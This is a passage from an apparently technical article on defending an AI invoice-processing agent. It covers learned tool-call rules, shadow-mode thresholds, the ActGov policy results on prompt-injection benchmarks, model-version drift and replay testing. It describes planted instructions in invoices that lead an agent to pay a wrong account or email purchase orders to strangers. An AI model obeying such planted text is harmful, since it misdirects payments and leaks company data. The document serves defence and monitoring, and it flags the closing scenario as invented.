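2. For each tool, track the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next call will be of a new kind.
3. When the estimate for a tool falls to 2%, freeze the learned rule for that tool and start shadow mode.
4. Have a clerk check each call the rule would have blocked, in case it was an attack.
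5. Enforce the rule after 149 legitimate calls in a row without a would-be false alarm, provided that it would also have blocked every forged test call.

If 149 calls produce no false alarms, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 2% on the false alarm rate. If the company changes the learned rule, the count starts again, because calls used to learn a rule can't also test it.

Tools with frequent, uniform calls will qualify for learned rules first. For example, a purchase order lookup needs only an order number, while replies to suppliers vary widely. If a company waited until one policy could cover every tool, the lookups would go without a learned rule for months.

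Rules about the order of tools can also take a long time, because the traces must include every legitimate step from one tool to the next. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. If there are *r* such steps and each appears in at least a share *p* of runs, the traces will include all of them with probability 1 − *δ* after *N* runs, where:

*N* ≥ ln(*r*/*δ*)/*p*

Suppose the invoice agent has eight legitimate steps and the rarest appears in 4% of runs. To be 95% confident of seeing all eight, the company needs 127 runs, or about five weeks. If the rarest step appears in 1% of runs, the company needs 508, or about 20 weeks. The formula assumes independent runs, and the company has to guess *p*, the rarest step's frequency, because it can't measure the frequency of a step it hasn't seen.

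### Combining specifications, normal work and attacks

*ActGov*, which drafts rules from tool specifications, also uses traces to refine them. It reduces each tool call to a fixed set of facts. Ordinary code determines some of these, such as whether the call sends data outside. A language model determines others by choosing from a short list, such as whether an account number came from the user, a trusted document or planted text. Because the rules use only these facts, a rule about payments can cover suppliers the agent has never paid.

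A language model writes the rules from three kinds of data:

- **Tool specifications** describe what each tool can do and how risky it is, which is enough for a first draft.
- **Traces of normal work** reveal rules that are too strict.
- **Traces of attacks** reveal missing conditions. The model's instructions allow it to use attacks to justify new restrictions, but never new permissions.

After each revision, an SMT solver checks the policy against safety requirements that the developers have written down. It searches for a combination of facts *r* and a decision *v* such that:

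*P*(*r*, *v*) and not *A*(*r*, *v*)

Here *P* means that the policy would produce that decision, and *A* means that the decision meets the requirement. If the solver finds such a case, the model has to revise the policy. Once the solver finds none, an administrator reviews the rules and freezes them.

The solver can't check whether the language model identified the facts correctly. If the model wrongly labeled the account ending 9051 as coming from a trusted document, a formally correct policy could still allow the payment.

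The researchers used half the attack cases in AgentDojo and AgentDyn to build policies and the other half to test them. GPT-5.5 wrote the rules over ten rounds, with human review. Each cell gives the figure for the undefended agent, then the figure with ActGov.

| Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 65.0% → 58.6% |
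| AgentDyn | MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 54.6% |
| AgentDyn | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% | 72.9% → 51.1% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% | 41.4% → 34.3% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% | 85.7% → 67.3% |
| AgentDojo | MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% → 0% | 85.7% → 73.5% | 85.7% → 70.0% |
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 83.9% → 71.3% |
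| AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% | 69.0% → 60.6% |

ActGov's advantage over other defences was largest on AgentDyn, where unattacked agents completed 3% to 22% of tasks with Progent and 3% to 30% with DRIFT. Unlike ActGov, neither of these defences had learned from the benchmark. The completion rates for unattacked AgentDyn tasks are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that the researchers tested all 60 ordinary tasks, including some that ActGov had learned from. On AgentDojo, an agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro and Progent completed 81.6% of unattacked tasks, more than with ActGov, and only 0.8% of attacks succeeded.

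The experiments don't show how much each kind of data contributed, because the researchers never removed one kind at a time. They varied the total amount in a simpler version with five rounds and no human review. With half the training data, the agent completed 53.3% of unattacked AgentDyn tasks, and with a quarter it completed 50.0%, a difference of two tasks. Attack success was 0.7% in both cases. The model used to write the rules mattered more than the amount of data, and completion fell to about 30% with each of two weaker models.

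The published rules roughly show how much ActGov learned from particular tasks. Eight of its 19 rules apply in both benchmarks, including a ban on sending data outside when the task doesn't call for it. The other 11 each apply in only one. Some of these look like fixes for specific failures, such as a ban on checking the bank balance before paying a bill unless the user asked for the check.

Those repairs didn't prepare ActGov for unfamiliar work. With a policy learned on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10% of unattacked tasks. With a policy learned on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% on AgentDojo. A company that borrowed such a policy would probably be safe from most attacks, but its clerks would have to handle most invoices themselves.

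A company with a new agent has tool specifications on day 0, but no traces of normal work or attacks. It could get both by replaying old invoices, as described earlier, with forged ones added. ActGov doesn't report how well the first draft works without such traces.

### How behaviour shifts between model versions

Even a well-tested learned rule depends on the version of the agent whose traces it was learned from. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared successive models on the same 110 programming tasks with the same agent software. In the table, "sed -n" is a command that displays chosen lines of a file.

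| Model | Actions per task | Share of actions that read files | Share of reads using "sed -n" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 32.3% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 | 28.4% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 | 25.8% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 29.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 26.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 30.3% | 76.4% |

The share of actions that agents spent reading files hardly changed, but how they read them changed abruptly between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A baseline of broad activities might therefore remain useful after an update that makes a baseline of exact commands misleading.

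Random variation is unlikely to explain differences this large. When the researchers split one agent's runs in half, the two halves differed on three or more of six measures less than 1% of the time. Pairs of different models with nearly equal success rates differed on three or more measures 97% of the time.

A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest level tested increased its actions per task from 24.2 to 43.4. A company that records only the model's name would miss this change.

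*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) also found that some behaviors changed much more than others from one model to another. Four models each made between 13.1 and 13.8 calls per task to the systems they were working on. But GPT-5.4 consulted its past records 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times.

Choosing a new model from the same company helps only a little. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measured how much models differ in their mix of tools. On its scale, where zero means no difference, the average distance was 0.379 between models from the same company and 0.446 between models from different companies.

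Providers can also change a model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect being studied appeared in May but in none of the eight June runs. The researchers infer a silent update, though they note that this is only one case. The invoice company could catch such changes by replaying a fixed set of old invoices every week.

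### What to keep after a change

*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends a full restart whenever the model changes. The company suspends the agent, discards the baseline and builds a new one, and the agent returns only after passing its tests again. This is safe, but it discards information that the change may not have affected.

A company could instead list what each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model, a tool or a policy. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes this so that a change to one of them cancels only the evidence that depends on it. In a hypothetical example from *SCAFFOLD* (2026), an invoice-checking agent has passed 12 checks before its tax software changes. The company would repeat only the checks that rely on that software. This approach works only if the list of dependencies is complete.

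For the invoice agent, a reasonable division might be:

| Change | Might keep | Rebuild or test again | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Order of tools, provisionally | Alarm thresholds, arguments, timing | Moderate |
| New tool | Argument rules for the other tools | Order of tools, detectors that read tool names | Moderate |
| Changed prompt | Facts about suppliers and accounts | Order of tools, wording of replies | Weak |
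| New users | Facts about suppliers and accounts | Types and frequency of requests | Mostly reasoning |
| Long inactivity | Old baseline, for comparison only | Rates, supplier list, model behaviour | Mostly reasoning |

Cho and colleagues found that one model's map mostly fits another's runs, which is the main support for keeping the order of tools. Sanna's cross-model study is the main reason to rebuild detectors. Liu and colleagues' detector of careless behaviour did better. It flagged 16.0% of an unfamiliar model's runs, the same as the share labelled anomalous, so even its threshold seemed to carry over. But it had learned from five other models, and most companies have traces from only one.

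New tools usually bring new tasks, and detectors can handle both badly. Abbasi and colleagues found this when they hid tool names and when they switched benchmarks.

Even a cosmetic edit to the invoice agent's instructions needs a test, because it may disturb the agent's work as much as a change in meaning would. *AgentDiff* (2026) compared changes in a question's meaning with changes in its presentation. On one set of maths problems, changes in meaning disturbed the agents' later steps more deeply, by 0.38 steps on average, but on two other sets of questions there was no reliable difference.

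New users may ask for different things, and an agent that has been idle may have to deal with new suppliers or run on a model that was updated without notice. Microsoft's Learning Mode treats inactive agents as new for this reason. Old records of which account belongs to which supplier are still useful after a change of users or an idle period, as long as someone checks them against the current register.

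An agent's memory can also hide the effect of switching to a new model. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model take over a series of tasks from another, along with its transcripts. When Qwen3.5-27B inherited shopping transcripts from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned the budget and verification almost as rarely as the smaller model did. Summarising the transcripts reduced this imitation. An agent might therefore seem unchanged just after the switch, then behave differently as newer work replaces the old transcripts. The company should test the new model both with and without the old memory.

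### Telling an update from an attack

When an agent's behaviour changes, a security team can first check for a recent update. AWS recommends showing anomalies alongside configuration and model changes. Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, makes a similar case for ARMO's product, which records the model version and tools that actually ran.

But an attack can happen just after an update. In Ben Naim's example, a planted instruction reaches a customer support agent during a release, when the real alert is mixed in with many harmless ones. The change record would explain the harmless alerts, and a hurried analyst might assume it explained the attack too.

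Replaying old tasks is a better test. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay in which a new model works on a past case and receives the tool outputs recorded at the time. The company can also give the new invoices to the old version, if it is still available. Comparing the results helps to identify the cause:

| Where the new behaviour appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
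| New version, on old invoices that someone has checked | The update |
| Old version, on new invoices | The invoices, which may contain an attack or a new kind of work |
| Only the new version, on new invoices | Unclear; the new version may obey an instruction that the old one ignored |

An update that causes a change in behaviour can still be malicious, as when an updated email tool starts copying purchase orders to a stranger. The company has to judge the new behaviour as well as find its source.

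When the new version makes a call that the old one never made, there is no recorded output to return. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a partial solution that runs new code at chosen points and takes everything else from the record. For the invoice agent, test copies of the purchase order and payment systems could answer the new calls.

*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of replayed requests whose outcome changes between versions. If the only outcomes are "pay" and "ask a clerk", this measure would miss a new version paying a different bank account, so the company should count the account as part of the outcome. It should also replay the requests twice on the old version, because models don't always give the same result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which repeat runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time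 for one model and 7.0% for another.

Replay tests work better when they check conditions instead of exact text. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) compared the two methods on updates to agents' skills. Agents that had passed condition-based tests passed 90.3% of separate hidden tests, while those checked by exact matching passed 71.0%. In another trial with 300 harmful updates and 300 harmless ones, the condition-based tests missed 11% of the harmful updates and wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless ones. For the invoice agent, a test could check that the account matches the supplier register, whatever the wording of the reply.

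### The invoice agent from day 0 to a model update

The company starts the agent on a Monday, and it handles five invoices each working day. All the figures below are invented.

| Point | Earlier runs | Main control | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0 | Fixed rules, and a clerk who approves every payment | None |
| Day 14 | 50 | Fixed rules, and a clerk who approves every payment | Lookup rule enters shadow mode |
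| Day 60 | 220 | Fixed rules, with a clerk for new accounts and payments over $5,000 | Lookup rule enforced; payment rule enters shadow mode |
| Day 77, new model | 275 | Fixed rules, and a clerk who approves every payment again | All learned rules return to shadow mode |

On day 0, the supplier register rule blocks the payment to the account ending 9051, and a similar rule blocks emails to strangers. The clerk looks for mistakes that the rules don't cover, such as paying the same invoice twice.

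By day 14, every run has included one lookup, always for the order number in the email. The estimated chance of a new kind of lookup is therefore zero, so the company freezes a rule that allows only order-number lookups of this kind. Ten of the 50 payments went to accounts that the agent has paid only once, which puts the estimated chance that the next payment goes to a new account at 20%, so the company keeps updating the payment rule. The clerk still approves every payment, because 50 correct payments are consistent with an error rate as high as 5.8%.

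**Day 60.** In shadow mode, the lookup rule would have raised no false alarms on 170 invoices and would have blocked all 20 forged test calls, so the company starts enforcing it. If a planted instruction now tells the agent to look up fifty other orders, the learned rule stops it, which the supplier register rule couldn't do. Only two accounts have appeared just once in 220 payments, so the payment rule can enter shadow mode. The clerk has approved 220 payments in a row, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.4%, and now reviews only the riskier ones.

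An anomaly detector can also start raising alerts. The company used the first 50 runs to train the detector's scoring method and the other 170 to set its threshold. Those 170 runs are enough for a 1% false alarm rate.

On day 77, before switching to the new model, the company replays all 275 old invoices overnight on a test copy of its systems. The new version pays the same account every time, but in 33 runs (12%) it looks up the order again just before paying. The old version never did this in its replays, so the update is the likely cause. The second lookup is harmless and might catch a cancelled order, but the enforced rule would have blocked it.

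The company changes the rule to allow two lookups of the same order and runs it in shadow mode for another 149 live invoices, which takes about six weeks. It resets the detector's threshold using the replayed runs, but leaves out timing, since the test systems respond faster than the real ones. The second cold start is shorter than the first because the company now has its own tasks to replay.

Two days later, the agent tries to send a purchase order to an outside address. The fixed rule blocks the email, but a clerk wonders whether this is another harmless effect of the update. None of the 275 replays contained such an email. When the company gives the same invoice to the old version of the agent, it also tries to send the purchase order. The clerk opens the invoice and finds the planted instruction in the small print.
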